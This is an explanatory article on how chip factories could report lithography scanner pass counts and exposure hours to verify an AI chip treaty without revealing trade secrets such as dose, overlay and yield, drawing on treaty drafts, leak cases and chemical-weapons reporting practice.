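# Privacy-preserving reporting of lithography scanner use for treaty verification

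## What a treaty would check at a scanner, and who must not see the rest

Privacy-preserving reporting of lithography scanner use is a proposed way for a chip factory to prove how much it has produced without revealing its manufacturing methods. Lithography scanners print circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Every advanced chip goes through them dozens of times, and they record each pass in detail. A treaty that limited or tracked production of artificial intelligence (AI) chips could use those records as evidence. But the records also contain process settings that foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs, guard as trade secrets.

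No treaty in force requires this kind of reporting, and nobody appears to have published a complete design for it. The ideas behind it come from research on how governments could verify agreements on AI, from inspection practice in nuclear and chemical arms control, and from general cryptography.

### How a scanner prints a layer

A wafer is a thin disc of silicon, 300 millimetres across in a modern chip factory, or fab. Before each print, a machine beside the scanner spreads a light-sensitive film called resist over the wafer. The scanner then maps the wafer's surface and finds the alignment marks that earlier steps left on it. Light strikes the reticle, or mask, a plate that carries the pattern for one layer at four times its final size. An optical system shrinks the image and projects it onto the resist. The scanner sweeps the reticle and the wafer past a narrow slit of light to print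 a rectangle of at most 26 by 33 millimetres, then moves on to the next. About a hundred such rectangles cover the wafer.

Other machines then develop the resist, etch the pattern into the material underneath and lay down fresh material, and the wafer goes back to a scanner for its next pattern. Each trip a wafer makes through a scanner to print one pattern is an exposure pass. A chip is a stack of layers, with transistors at the bottom and wiring above, so a wafer of advanced chips needs several dozen passes. Some layers need more than one pass because their lines are too close together to print at once, so engineers split the pattern across two or more reticles.

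There are two main kinds of scanner. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and print the finest layers. Deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines use longer wavelengths, mostly 193 or 248 nanometres, and print the rest. Fabs process wafers in lots, usually of 25, and a lot can take months to finish, so a month's passes belong to wafers at every stage of completion. Some passes never lead to a product, because engineers run test wafers, and when a print comes out badly they strip the resist and print it again.

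Dose is the light energy the scanner delivers per unit of wafer area, in millijoules per square centimetre. Overlay is how accurately one printed layer lines up with the layer beneath, in nanometres. The scanner's exposure log records the dose for each pass, along with the time, wafer, lot, reticle and other settings. It also records the scanner's alignment measurements and corrections, but not the resulting overlay, which fabs normally measure on separate machines after developing the resist. Yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, is not in the log either, because it comes from electrical tests near the end of the line. A foundry's engineers routinely combine all these data to find out which step is spoiling chips. A competitor could learn from dose and overlay because they reflect choices that took the foundry years to get right.

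### What AI treaty proposals ask of fabs

AI treaty proposals involve fabs because the computing power to train the largest AI models comes from thousands of specialised chips, which very few plants can make. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) puts the number of facilities that fabricate cutting-edge AI chips below twenty. Only one company, the Dutch firm ASML, makes EUV scanners.

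The text closest to an actual treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian research organisation that wants governments to halt work on superintelligent AI. It drafts a full agreement led by the United States and China. Under Article VI, an international technical body would monitor any plant that makes or might make AI chips, and would follow the chips from fabrication through testing, packaging and assembly into a declared data centre. Production would stop wherever monitoring is not feasible. A council, whose only initial members are the United States and China, could also cap yearly output to prevent any country from stockpiling chips and then leaving the agreement.

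The drafters leave the method for measuring output to an annex they have not yet written. Article VI also contains nothing on a foundry's process data. Article IV, by contrast, protects AI developers' information. It gives officials supervised and logged access to training code and data, with safeguards against copying, and bars inspectors from taking storage devices off the site. Scher and colleagues list leaks of sensitive information through verification among the drawbacks of their plan as a whole.

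Scher and Thiergart give fab inspections one entry in a long table of mechanisms. Inspectors would use cameras, staff interviews and inventory audits to check that a fab has the capacity it claims, builds any agreed control features into its chips, and doesn't make or distribute chips without authorisation. Scher and Thiergart's detailed discussion of secrecy is about protecting AI developers. They describe, for instance, a jointly trusted data centre that would re-run a declared computing job and report only whether the declaration was true, but they propose nothing comparable for fabs.

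Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Verification methods for international AI agreements* that inspectors who find EUV machines at a site know roughly what kind of chip it can make, and that the floor area or the number of lithography machines puts an upper bound on how many. That bound can be loose. Suppose, with invented figures, that a fab has ten EUV scanners, each able to handle 150 wafers an hour. Over a 720-hour month they could complete at most 1,080,000 passes, or 54,000 wafers if each needs 20 EUV passes. If the foundry declares 30,000 wafers, the machine count still allows for 24,000 undeclared ones. Maintenance and idle time would narrow the gap in practice, but closing it takes evidence of what the machines did. Wasil and colleagues mention trade secrets once, when they suggest limiting access so that inspectors can rule out a forbidden training run without seeing the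 developer's work. They suggest no equivalent for process data.

In an appendix to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) sketches how inspectors might collect that evidence of use by applying nuclear inspection methods to AI chips. Cutting-edge fabs would report their chips and chip-making machines, much as nuclear plants account for uranium, and instruments on the machines or their power supply would monitor production. He calls this an illustration, not a policy recommendation. In a footnote, he adds that directly inspecting chip-making machines, to make sure that they build the required features into chips, might disrupt production and raise "stronger information security concerns" than inspecting finished chips. He does not apply this concern to the production instruments, although a sensor inside a scanner would seem to raise it at least as much.

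Existing proposals cover fabs thinly. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, of which six include some form of chip production tracking, three include fab inspections, and two include caps on production. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that tracking chips from the fab onward, together with export controls and a halt at any fab that inspectors cannot track, would be technically sufficient today to keep new chips under control, because there are few suppliers. A foundry's refusal to open its logs would be one of the legal, commercial and sovereignty obstacles that they set aside, though they concede that such obstacles may get in the way before technical limits do.

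*Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to addressing the secrecy problem, though its concern is whether someone has tampered with a chip during design or manufacture, not how many chips a plant has made. It calls for neutral third-party verifiers and privacy-preserving data sharing to overcome the industry's secrecy. An inspectorate that could check production data for tampering without exposing it would also have solved much of the counting problem. A post from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a university research group, notes that a scheme that is reasonable for aggregate road-traffic patterns could be impractical for state secrets or the Coca-Cola formula. Counting may therefore be the easier case, because a fab's monthly total is more like the traffic data, while its settings for each layer are more like the formula.

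### Where official talks stand in late 2026

Governments have not yet taken up any of this. In September 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI. The White House said the dialogue would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Stan (2026) described its subject as the technology's risks and benefits (*US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

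On 10 November the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, gave more detail on the agenda. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), it comprised a direct channel for warning each other of serious incidents, an exchange of practices for testing models before release, and keeping human judgment in command. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), relaying Bessent's account, reports they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Bessent also said that the United States would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China, but a sales restriction concerns who may buy, and American authorities can impose it alone. None of these accounts mentions a limit on how many chips either country makes, or monitoring of the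 fabs that make them.

### The claim and its two halves

A cap on production needs a statement that somebody can check. The proposals do not supply one for scanners, but the simplest that an exposure log could support is this: site X made no more than N wafer passes in period T. In symbols, if S is the set of scanners at the site and n(s, T) is the number of passes on scanner s during the period, the claim is

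Σ n(s, T) ≤ N, summed over every scanner s in S.

Choosing passes as the unit is itself a way of protecting secrets. A treaty would more naturally limit chips, and the two are related roughly as follows:

working chips ≈ (passes ÷ passes per wafer) × chips per wafer × yield

The foundry guards its yield, and passes per wafer can reveal how it builds its layers. To prove it met a limit on working chips, it would have to disclose those figures or prove something about them. A limit on passes avoids this but is less precise. In the invented example above, 600,000 EUV passes mean 30,000 wafers at 20 passes each but only 24,000 at 25 each. A count of passes also mixes AI chips with phone processors, because both may run on the same scanners. Scher and colleagues point out that finished AI chips are easy to tell from other chips, partly because they have large amounts of high-bandwidth memory.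 But a wafer halfway through the line has no memory attached, and at the scanner the reticle is the main clue to the product. A cap on AI chips alone would therefore bring reticle identities, and with them customers' order volumes, into the evidence. EUV and DUV passes also need separate limits, or at least separate counts. Chinese foundries have made fairly advanced chips on DUV machines by splitting dense layers over several passes, and a treaty that counted only EUV passes would miss those chips.

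A verifier (the body or state that checks the declaration) needs to know that the declared figures are both correct and complete. They are correct if the total is the true sum of the logged passes and each logged pass took place as recorded. They are complete if no wafer passed through a scanner without being logged and every scanner at the site is on the list. If the treaty limits a whole country rather than one site, the verifier must also rule out a secret fab elsewhere.

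Baker's appendix covers each way of hiding output separately. A scanner's records could add much more to some of his checks than to others. The last column below is inference.

| Way of hiding output | Checks that Baker suggests | What scanner records could add |
|---|---|---|
| Declared machines make more than the foundry reports | Instruments on machines or power systems; monitoring of material purchases; constant watch on what leaves the gates | A direct count, if the log is genuine and has no gaps |
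| Undeclared machines run inside a declared fab | Inspections; checks of the building's layout for secret rooms; monitoring of machine purchases and deliveries | Little by themselves; the tool maker's delivery list would help more |
| An undeclared fab operates elsewhere | Satellites and other national intelligence; monitoring of suppliers' sales; short-notice inspections of suspect sites | Nothing |

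Nuclear inspection suggests that finding undeclared sites will be harder than monitoring declared ones. Baker's review of the record found no sign that any state had diverted a significant quantity of nuclear material from a plant under the comprehensive safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN-linked body that inspects civil nuclear sites. But the same safeguards repeatedly failed to detect plants that states had never declared. In three of four states where the agency investigated what turned out to be undeclared facilities, it did so mainly or entirely because of tips from intelligence agencies. The fourth was Iraq, where inspectors had exceptional powers after the Gulf War.

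Uranium enrichment scatters particles that inspectors can detect at some distance, and Baker sees no obvious counterpart for AI. But a fab needs equipment from a handful of suppliers, and Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that covert fabs cannot produce frontier AI chips today because such plants are too large and complex to build in secret. They expect this to hold for some years. Their conclusion applies less to an extra DUV scanner in a declared fab, since DUV machines are far more numerous than EUV machines and more than one company makes them.

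### Who may learn what

None of the proposals specifies which party may see which data, so the allocation below is inferred from each party's interests and what it can already see.

| Party | What it sees today | What it could learn under a treaty | What it should not see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foundry | Its own logs in full | Whether the verifier accepts its declaration | Which entries inspectors will check, until they check them |
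| Foundry's customers (chip designers) | The progress of their own orders | Whether the site kept to its limit | Other customers' volumes and designs |
| Tool maker | Performance data from the scanners it sold | The totals, if it helps to confirm them | Yield, and which products run on which machine |
| Host government | Whatever domestic law entitles it to | The declaration | Settings that it has no other legal right to see |
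| Foreign government | Satellite images, trade data, its own intelligence | Whether the claim holds | Settings, customers and, ideally, exact volumes |
| Rival foundry | Public filings and industry estimates | Only what the treaty parties publish | Everything else |
| Inspectorate | Nothing until the treaty grants access | Enough to judge both halves of the claim | Settings, outside agreed exceptions |

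Some of these rows overlap. A foreign government may own or subsidise a rival foundry, and then only the government's self-restraint would keep it from passing on what it learns. The inspectorate may also share information. In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body passes what it learns about declared training runs to the United States and China, to help them verify independently. If chip data were shared the same way, a foundry would have to assume that anything an inspector saw would reach both governments.

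Host governments may want to protect the foundry's secrets as a national asset, but they may also have the most to gain from helping it cheat, so a verifier cannot simply take their word for the figures. Taiwan is the most important host, since its company TSMC fabricates almost all of the most advanced logic chips, but it might not be a party to the treaty. Scher and colleagues suggest borrowing from nuclear practice, where Taiwan is outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections through a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States.

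The tool maker is the one outsider that already receives data from inside the fab. *Equipment and Fab Integration Solutions* (Reback, 2025), a slide deck from a conference of the software company PDF Solutions, includes a talk by an ASML engineer on how this works. ASML has used PDF Solutions' secureWISE system since 2005, and it supports all of ASML's tools. ASML uses it to monitor performance automatically, download data files on a schedule or as needed, and view a machine's screen remotely. An ASML engineer can take control of the machine only after an operator approves. ASML counts confidentiality, encryption and access control among its key requirements. The volume of machine data has tripled over ten years.

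Competing foundries all let ASML monitor their scanners, which suggests that they will share machine data when the terms suit them. ASML therefore holds a second set of records, which a verifier might one day use to check a foundry's declaration. But the slides do not list which log fields leave the fab, and a link built for maintenance need not carry a complete count of passes. Foundries get faster repairs and less downtime in return for sharing data, and ASML would lose customers if it leaked that data. An inspectorate could not offer repairs, and it would answer to governments, one of which might be backing a foundry's closest competitor.

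## What dose, overlay and yield figures would tell a rival

The harm from showing a foundry's records to outsiders would vary greatly by data field. Overlay and yield are not in the exposure log, but a treaty could require them too. Published accounts of leaks and disputes rarely describe individual settings, so what follows about dose, focus, overlay, rework and downtime is inferred from how lithography works.

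### What each field gives away

Engineers choose a **dose** for every layer, balancing defects against cost. An EUV photon carries about 14 times as much energy as one from a 193-nanometre DUV machine, so the same dose delivers far fewer photons. At an illustrative 30 millijoules per square centimetre, about 20 EUV photons land on each square nanometre of resist. The number varies at random from spot to spot, and where too few land, the printed line can break or merge with its neighbour. A higher dose reduces these defects but slows the scanner, which makes each wafer more expensive. Foundries find the lowest acceptable dose by printing test wafers and counting defects. A rival that knew this dose could start its own search close to it, but would still need to know the resist, because a dose that suits one resist may ruin another. Dose is also hard to hide completely, because a rival could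 roughly estimate the average from exposure hours and wafer counts.

**Focus** is the height of the wafer relative to the plane where the image is sharpest. Engineers usually set it together with dose. They print a test wafer on which dose varies by column and focus by row, then measure the lines to find the settings that give the right width. The log contains the settings they chose, and months of small corrections would show how far a layer can drift before it fails. A competitor with this information could skip some test wafers. Focus settings are less useful than dose settings on a different scanner, because part of each focus setting compensates for the quirks of the original machine.

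**Overlay** limits how small a foundry can make its features. A rival would learn from the measured figures what tolerance it has to reach, and from the alignment corrections in the log how the foundry reaches it, including which earlier layer each new one is aligned to. Overlay matters most where a foundry splits a dense layer over several DUV passes, because an error between two passes changes the spacing of the finished lines. Anyone who tracked a Chinese foundry's overlay from month to month could make a fair guess at when its next process would work.

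The **rework rate** is the share of passes that engineers strip and print again. A high rate on one layer shows that the foundry struggles with that step. A rate that falls steadily across all layers suggests that a new process is nearly ready for customers, and a competitor could time its own launch or price cuts accordingly.

**Yield** gives away the most in a single number, because it largely sets the cost of a chip:

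cost per working chip = cost of a wafer ÷ (chips per wafer × yield)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a wafer costs $18,000 and has room for 60 chips. At a yield of 50 per cent it gives 30 working chips at $600 each, and at 80 per cent it gives 48 at $375. A rival that knew the yield would know roughly how far the foundry could cut its prices. It could also apply the figure to other products. In the simplest textbook model, fatal defects fall on the wafer at random, and

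yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the chip in square centimetres and D is the average number of fatal defects per square centimetre. If a chip of 8 square centimetres has a yield of 45 per cent, D is about 0.1, so a phone chip of 1 square centimetre on the same process should have a yield of about 90 per cent. Real yield models are more complicated, but one accurate figure still goes a long way.

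A wafer count for each product would expose the foundry's customers more than the foundry itself. Anyone who can match the log's reticles to products can see each designer's orders, often months before the chips go on sale. A rival designer could infer a launch date or a fall in demand, and a rival foundry could identify the customers most worth trying to win over. The count would also show when a new process moves from a few trial lots to thousands of wafers a month.

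**Machine downtime** reveals less about the process, but it shows how much spare capacity a fab has. That helps customers negotiate prices and competitors guess whether the fab can take a large order. A long stoppage on several scanners may also mean engineers are converting a line to a new process.

### Which fields a verifier needs

The fields that would do the most harm if a rival saw them are mostly useless for checking how many passes a site made. The ranking below is a judgement, and it assumes that a foreign competitor gets the figures and that the treaty limits passes.

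| Field | Harm if leaked | Use in checking a total of passes |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | Very high | None |
| Dose and focus, by layer | High | None for the sum; some for spotting forged entries |
| Overlay and alignment corrections | High | None for the sum; some for spotting forged entries |
| Wafers per product | High, mainly for customers | None |
| Rework rate | Medium | Little; it helps to convert passes into wafers |
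| Machine downtime | Low to medium | Considerable; it helps to explain why output fell short of capacity |
| Number of passes | Low for most firms | Essential |

Yield would tell a rival the most on its own, because it can be interpreted without other data. Dose, focus and overlay would together reveal more if the rival had them for every layer and knew which resists were used, since it would then have much of the recipe for printing the chip.

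An inspector would also need yield to verify a cap on working chips, or the count per product to verify a cap on AI chips alone. Detailed settings help to show that a log is genuine, because a foundry that invented entries would have to keep times, doses and alignment readings consistent, which gets harder the more of them the inspector can see. A log that gives only a count reveals less to a rival but is easier to fake.

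### What chipmakers guard in practice

Equipment suppliers might also want process data, as a recent theft from TSMC shows. Chen Li-ming left an engineering job at TSMC for the marketing department of Tokyo Electron's Taiwanese unit, which sells chipmaking machines to TSMC. Prosecutors said that from mid-2023 he got former colleagues to supply trade secrets, and that Tokyo Electron used them to improve its etching machines and win orders for TSMC's 2-nanometre process (Taipei Times, 2026). TSMC reported irregularities to the authorities in July 2025, and prosecutors indicted Chen and two TSMC engineers in August.

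In April 2026 Taiwan's Intellectual Property and Commercial Court sentenced Chen to ten years in prison, the two engineers to three and two years, and another TSMC employee, Chen Wei-chieh, to six. It also imposed a suspended fine of NT$150 million (about US$4.8 million) on Tokyo Electron, which said that neither the court nor the company's own inquiry had found any organisational involvement. Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case* reported that the Supreme Court rejected both Chens' appeals on 30 July, making their sentences final.

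The beneficiary was a supplier, so a foundry would have reason to worry about inspection data reaching toolmakers as well as rival foundries. The court found that Chen had photographed and copied the material, according to AP's *Taiwan court sentences ex-Tokyo Electron staff to 10 years* (2026). A Chinese news item, 快科技's *台积电泄密案新进展* (2026), adds that colleagues logged in to TSMC's database remotely while he photographed the screen with his phone. An inspector could photograph an exposure log on a screen in the same way, and a rule against carrying storage devices off the site would not prevent it.

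Other thefts may involve governments. *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC manager for allegedly stealing chip secrets for China* (James, 2026) reports that prosecutors charged a former deputy manager in July 2026 with copying 21 confidential documents. The case grew out of an investigation into an alleged spy network linked to the Chinese military.

Chipmakers have also resisted lawful requests. During the 2021 chip shortage, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security asked companies for their inventory, production times and spare capacity, and for each product's top three customers with their estimated shares of its sales (*Request for Public Comments on Risks in the Semiconductor Supply Chain*, 2021). Replies were voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo threatened to compel them under the Defense Production Act.

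TSMC and Samsung both replied without identifying customers. Bloomberg reported at the time that Samsung cited its contracts. Samsung also left out inventory volumes and marked its whole submission confidential, according to Asia Business Daily. Hankyoreh's *S. Korean chipmakers submitted data to US, but left out sensitive information* (2021) reports that Washington compromised by letting companies group their sales under headings such as "automotive", "PC" and "mobile". The US Department of Commerce (2022) then published its findings as medians.

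A source quoted in *South Korean chip firms to omit detailed data* (Lee and Yang, 2021) said that memory-chip makers had more to lose than foundries from leaks about inventory and prices, because one memory design goes into many devices. Foundries make chips to order, so their customers' identities and order volumes are probably more sensitive than their inventory and prices.

The US CHIPS Act offered subsidies for new fabs, but applicants had to provide financial forecasts. KED Global's *Samsung, SK Hynix asked to swallow tough pill over US CHIPS Act* (2023) listed the data that the Korean firms objected to sharing: wafer numbers, operating rates, yields, chip prices and spending on materials. "Experts will be able to tell our strategy at a glance," one Korean industry source told Lee and Blanchard (2023), in *S.Korea, Taiwan chipmakers express concern about US subsidy criteria*. TSMC's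 chairman, Mark Liu, said that some of the subsidy conditions were unacceptable.

The official documents asked for less than these complaints suggest, at least in the first stage. NIST, the US standards agency that ran the programme, asked for monthly wafer capacity and prices in an optional spreadsheet. NIST's *Pre-Application Financial Model White Paper* (2023) mentions yield only as something applicants may discuss when explaining their capacity. NIST's *Guiding Principles for Full Application Financial Model* (2023) went further and suggested that forecasts could rest on assumed yield and price for each production segment, and on customer or wafer type. Wafer numbers were part of the complaint, but the figures reveal more in combination than any one does alone, because capacity, utilisation, yield and price together come close to a fab's profit and loss account.

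Applicants also had to consider who else might see their data. NIST said it would apply the legal exemptions for trade secrets to public records requests. But its terms let the programme office share applicants' data within the government, and the office had to coordinate with officials including the Director of National Intelligence. Worries about who sees company data have damaged arms control before, as when the United States rejected a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in 2001.

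### What analysts and teardowns already show

Some of these secrets are already public in rough form. Specialist laboratories buy finished chips, strip or cut them open, and photograph the layers under an electron microscope. They can measure the chip's area, which gives the number of chips per wafer. They can also count the layers and measure the line spacing, which lets an engineer estimate how many passes a wafer needs.

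A teardown shows the printed result of the dose and focus settings, but not the settings. It may show how far two layers are misaligned in one chip, but not how overlay varies across thousands of wafers or how the foundry corrects it. Rework and downtime leave no obvious trace. A teardown also can't show yield, since failed chips never reach a buyer.

Finished chips may also reveal production volume. In *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*, Cankaya notes that a standard chip identifier typically encodes the chip's production lot, its wafer and its position on the wafer, and that inspectors can read the identifier through a board's test pins. If a foundry numbers its lots in order, a rival who collected enough chips could estimate how many lots it had started. Cankaya wants TSMC to publish a cryptographic fingerprint of its chip records but would keep the number of chips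 in each batch undisclosed.

*The Lithography Loophole* (2026), by Ryan Fedasiuk and Julia Torres of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that yields on the 5-nanometre process of SMIC, China's leading foundry, are as low as 20 per cent and that its costs are 40 to 50 per cent above TSMC's. This estimate weakens the case for treating SMIC's yield as a complete secret, but the true figure would still be valuable, because each working chip would cost half as much to make at a yield of 40 per cent as at 20 per cent.

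Outsiders can therefore get rough figures for passes per wafer, yield and sometimes volume. They learn little about dose, focus, overlay corrections, rework or downtime. The argument that rivals already know everything supports releasing a total, but not the log.

### When the total is the secret

Most commercial foundries could probably accept publishing a monthly count of passes. TSMC's 2021 submission included a sales forecast similar to one it had already given investors, according to the Taipei Times (2021). China's government has more reason to object, because Washington is debating how many advanced chips Chinese fabs can make without EUV machines.

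Fedasiuk and Torres show how outsiders currently estimate that number. ASML shipped 129 immersion DUV machines, which print through a film of water for finer detail, in 2024. If 70 per cent went to China, it received about 90. Each can print at least 275 wafers an hour, or about 2.4 million passes a year if it never stopped. A 7-nanometre chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, and its dozen or so most critical layers need two to four passes each on these machines. They conclude that the 90 machines could sustain several million such wafers, though many would contain faulty chips. They use this estimate to argue that Washington should refuse most exports of advanced lithography machines to China and press the Netherlands to stop ASML from servicing those already there.

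The estimate describes the machines' potential rather than their actual use. Nick Brown of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, another think tank, discussed the MATCH Act, a bill to restrict both exports and servicing, in an October 2026 interview with the newsletter and podcast ChinaTalk. He estimated that China's existing machines could produce only about a tenth as many AI chips as the United States through 2035, even if they made nothing else. If China kept importing about 90 machines a year, he thought it might approach parity within a decade. His interviewer, Aqib Zakaria, called everyone's current estimates of each country's computing power "hazy".

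A verified total would remove some of that uncertainty. A higher total than expected would give supporters of the MATCH Act evidence for their case, while a lower one would show Washington that its controls were working and might lead it to keep them. The total could also reveal a stockpile. Fedasiuk and Torres say that most of the 800,000 AI accelerators that Huawei reportedly shipped in 2025 used chips from TSMC wafers imported before American sanctions took effect. Anyone who knew how many chips SMIC had made for Huawei could subtract that number from Huawei's shipments to estimate how much of the stockpile Huawei had used.

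A government in this position would want the verifier to learn only that output stayed below the cap. Even that could reveal roughly how much its fabs were making if negotiators had set the cap close to existing output.

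## Reporting only wafer counts and exposure hours

The simplest way to protect a foundry's settings is to keep the exposure log inside the company and send the verifier only totals. The design below is inferred, and its production figures are illustrative.

### From exposure log to monthly report

The treaty parties would first agree on a register of every scanner at the site, with each machine's type. During the month each scanner would write its log as usual. When the month ended, the foundry's software would count the passes on each machine and add up the hours it had spent exposing wafers. It would then add together all machines of the same type and send the verifier two sums for each type:

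W = Σ n(s, T) and H = Σ h(s, T), over every scanner s of that type at the site,

where n is the pass count, as before, and h is the exposure hours. The log would stay in the fab, where inspectors could later ask to check parts of it. A site making about 30,000 wafers a month might file this:

| Scanner type | Scanners on the register | Passes | Exposure hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV | 10 | 600,000 | 4,000 |
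| DUV, immersion | 12 | 825,000 | 3,000 |
| DUV, other | 12 | 750,000 | 3,750 |

The six sums replace about 2.2 million log entries, and they contain no dose, focus, alignment correction, reticle, lot or customer.

The parties would first have to define what counts as a pass and as an hour. Counting every pass, including test wafers and reprints, would overstate real output. But if the foundry could leave out test wafers, it could hide production wafers by labeling them as tests. A scanner also spends part of its time swapping and aligning wafers. If the treaty counted only the time when light reached the resist, anyone with both totals could work out the average dose. Including the handling time would make that estimate less precise.

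### Why passes and hours check each other

Dividing hours by passes gives the average time per pass, which is 24 seconds for the EUV scanners in the table. A scanner can't run faster than its design allows, so an average of 10 seconds would mean that the foundry had invented passes or left out hours. A very long average would suggest that it had left out passes. If the foundry reports its hours honestly but omits 200,000 of its 600,000 EUV passes, the average rises to 36 seconds, which is hard to explain. If it omits only 60,000, the average rises to about 27 seconds, and it could say that a new product needs a higher dose, which a verifier who can't see the dose would struggle to refute.

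A more careful foundry would cut both reported figures by a tenth. The average would stay at 24 seconds, and the 400 missing hours would look like idle time, 40 for each machine. To catch this, the verifier needs evidence of the hours from a source the foundry doesn't control. That evidence could come from instruments on machines or power supplies, as in Baker's sketch of fab monitoring, or from the tool maker's remote-monitoring files if they cover the whole month. Hours are probably easier to confirm this way than passes, because a meter can show that a machine was busy without showing how many wafers went through it.

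Each figure also makes up for a weakness in the other. If a scanner switches reticles to print two patterns during a single trip, a crude wafer count shows one pass, but the exposure hours nearly double. A foundry could get round a limit on hours alone by exposing wafers faster. Cutting the average exposure time per pass from 24 seconds to 20 would allow 720,000 passes in 4,000 hours instead of 600,000.

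### What to count, how finely and how soon

A count of finished wafers would be more relevant to a chip treaty than a count of passes and, if reported alone, would conceal how many passes each wafer needs. But scanner software can't identify a finished wafer without data on which layer comes last, so the count would have to draw on reticle or lot records. A foundry could also hold thousands of wafers one step short of completion and finish them after its government left the treaty. A count of passes would include those wafers as they accumulated. Reporting only exposure hours would obscure the number of wafers, but the verifier would miss any increase in scanner speed.

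Separate figures for each machine would help the verifier most, because it could compare a scanner's total with the tool maker's service records or ask why the machine had stopped for a week. Rivals who obtained the figures would see the same stoppages. Reporting only a combined total for the site hides the stoppages, but it also makes cheating harder to detect. If one scanner in ten secretly does 20 per cent more work than the foundry admits, the site's total is wrong by only 2 per cent.

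Reporting only company totals would hide which of a company's fabs was growing, but an inspector at one fab would have no declared figure to compare with the local logs. National totals protect firms only where a country has several of similar size. In Taiwan, where TSMC dominates advanced production, the national figure would be close to TSMC's own. Someone must also add up the companies' figures, and if a government office does it, the verifier depends on a party that may be helping to cheat. A sensible compromise would give site totals to the inspectorate and only national totals to other governments.

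Yearly reports would smooth out the monthly swings that reveal a product launch or a lost order, but they would also delay the detection of violations. Suppose the treaty allows the site's ten EUV scanners 7.2 million passes a year, or 600,000 a month, and the site runs each scanner continuously from January at 150 wafers an hour. It passes the limit in the seventh month and ends the year at almost 13 million passes. The excess is enough for 288,000 wafers at 20 passes each. If the report is due three months after the year ends, the verifier learns of this in the spring, whereas a monthly report would have shown the jump by the previous February.

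Delaying reports protects secrets in another way, because commercial information loses value with age. A rival planning next quarter's prices would learn little from a figure six months old. The right delay depends on how long a lot of wafers takes to finish. If that is about three months, a report that arrives within a few weeks gives warning while the extra wafers are still in production, but after six months the chips are already in use. Delay also gives the foundry time to rewrite its log, unless it makes a cryptographic commitment to each day's figures that same day.

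Negotiators don't have to get all these choices right at once. Baker found that the strongest nuclear inspection systems all grew out of weaker ones, and that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections of intermediate-range missiles before long-range ones. A treaty could likewise start by requiring only coarse totals, reported after a delay, and then require more detailed and prompt reports after a few years without leaks.

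### How much a band can hide

A site could report a band instead of an exact figure. Suppose the bands are 50,000 passes wide and the site reports "550,000 to 600,000" EUV passes. Outsiders could not tell whether orders fell by 3 per cent that month. But a site whose legitimate orders need 550,000 passes could add almost 50,000 more without changing its report. At 20 passes per wafer, that is 2,500 wafers a month, or 30,000 a year, which is a month's output. With 60 chips on a wafer and a yield of 50 per cent, those wafers would provide about 900,000 working chips a year. That is more than the number of AI accelerators Huawei reportedly shipped in 2025, although one accelerator can contain more than one chip.

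If the site reports the same band twelve times, its true total for the year is between 6.6 million and 7.2 million passes. A yearly cap reduces this uncertainty if there is evidence that the site kept to it.

| What the verifier has | Possible passes in the year | Most that could be hidden, in wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Twelve monthly bands of 550,000 to 600,000 | 6.6 to 7.2 million | 30,000 |
| The same bands, and proof that the year stayed under 6.8 million | 6.6 to 6.8 million | 10,000 |
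| The same bands, and one yearly total in a band of 50,000 | For example, 6.75 to 6.8 million | 2,500 |

The monthly bands alone can't supply the proof in the second row, because their upper ends add up to 7.2 million. The foundry could show the verifier an exact yearly figure, or use cryptography to prove that the total is under the cap without showing it. A cruder rule that needs neither is to count each month at the top of its band, so that a month reported as 550,000 to 600,000 counts as 600,000. Under a cap of 6.8 million, the site could then report that band at most four times and would have to stay in a lower band for the other eight months. It couldn't exceed the cap without filing a false report, but it would lose some output that the treaty permits.

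The uncertainty also grows with the number of sites, so ten fabs with the same bands could together hide ten times as much as one. For a small fab, a band of 50,000 might be most of its production. This kind of reporting also doesn't detect false logs. A foundry that deletes 100,000 entries would report a lower band, and the verifier would need inspections or outside measurements to find out.

### How chemical plants report in ranges

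Chemical companies have reported their production to an international inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), on partly similar terms since the Chemical Weapons Convention came into force in 1997. Many ingredients of chemical weapons have ordinary industrial uses, so the convention leaves civilian production legal and requires governments to declare it. The OPCW checks that the convention's 193 member states comply.

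The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the most worrying chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 covers weapons agents and ingredients with few peaceful uses, while Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry makes in bulk. The *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, sets out the Schedule 3 rules. Any site that makes more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical in a year must declare it within 90 days of the year's end and say which of five ranges its production falls in. Governments must also declare what they expect each site to make in the coming year. Part IX of the same annex applies wider ranges to ordinary organic chemicals, and the Federation of American Scientists reproduces the stricter rules for Schedule 2.

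| Kind of site | Production figure it declares |
|---|---|
| Makes, processes or consumes Schedule 2 chemicals | Exact yearly amounts, and the plant's capacity |
| Makes Schedule 3 chemicals | 30 to 200 tonnes; 200 to 1,000; 1,000 to 10,000; 10,000 to 100,000; above 100,000 |
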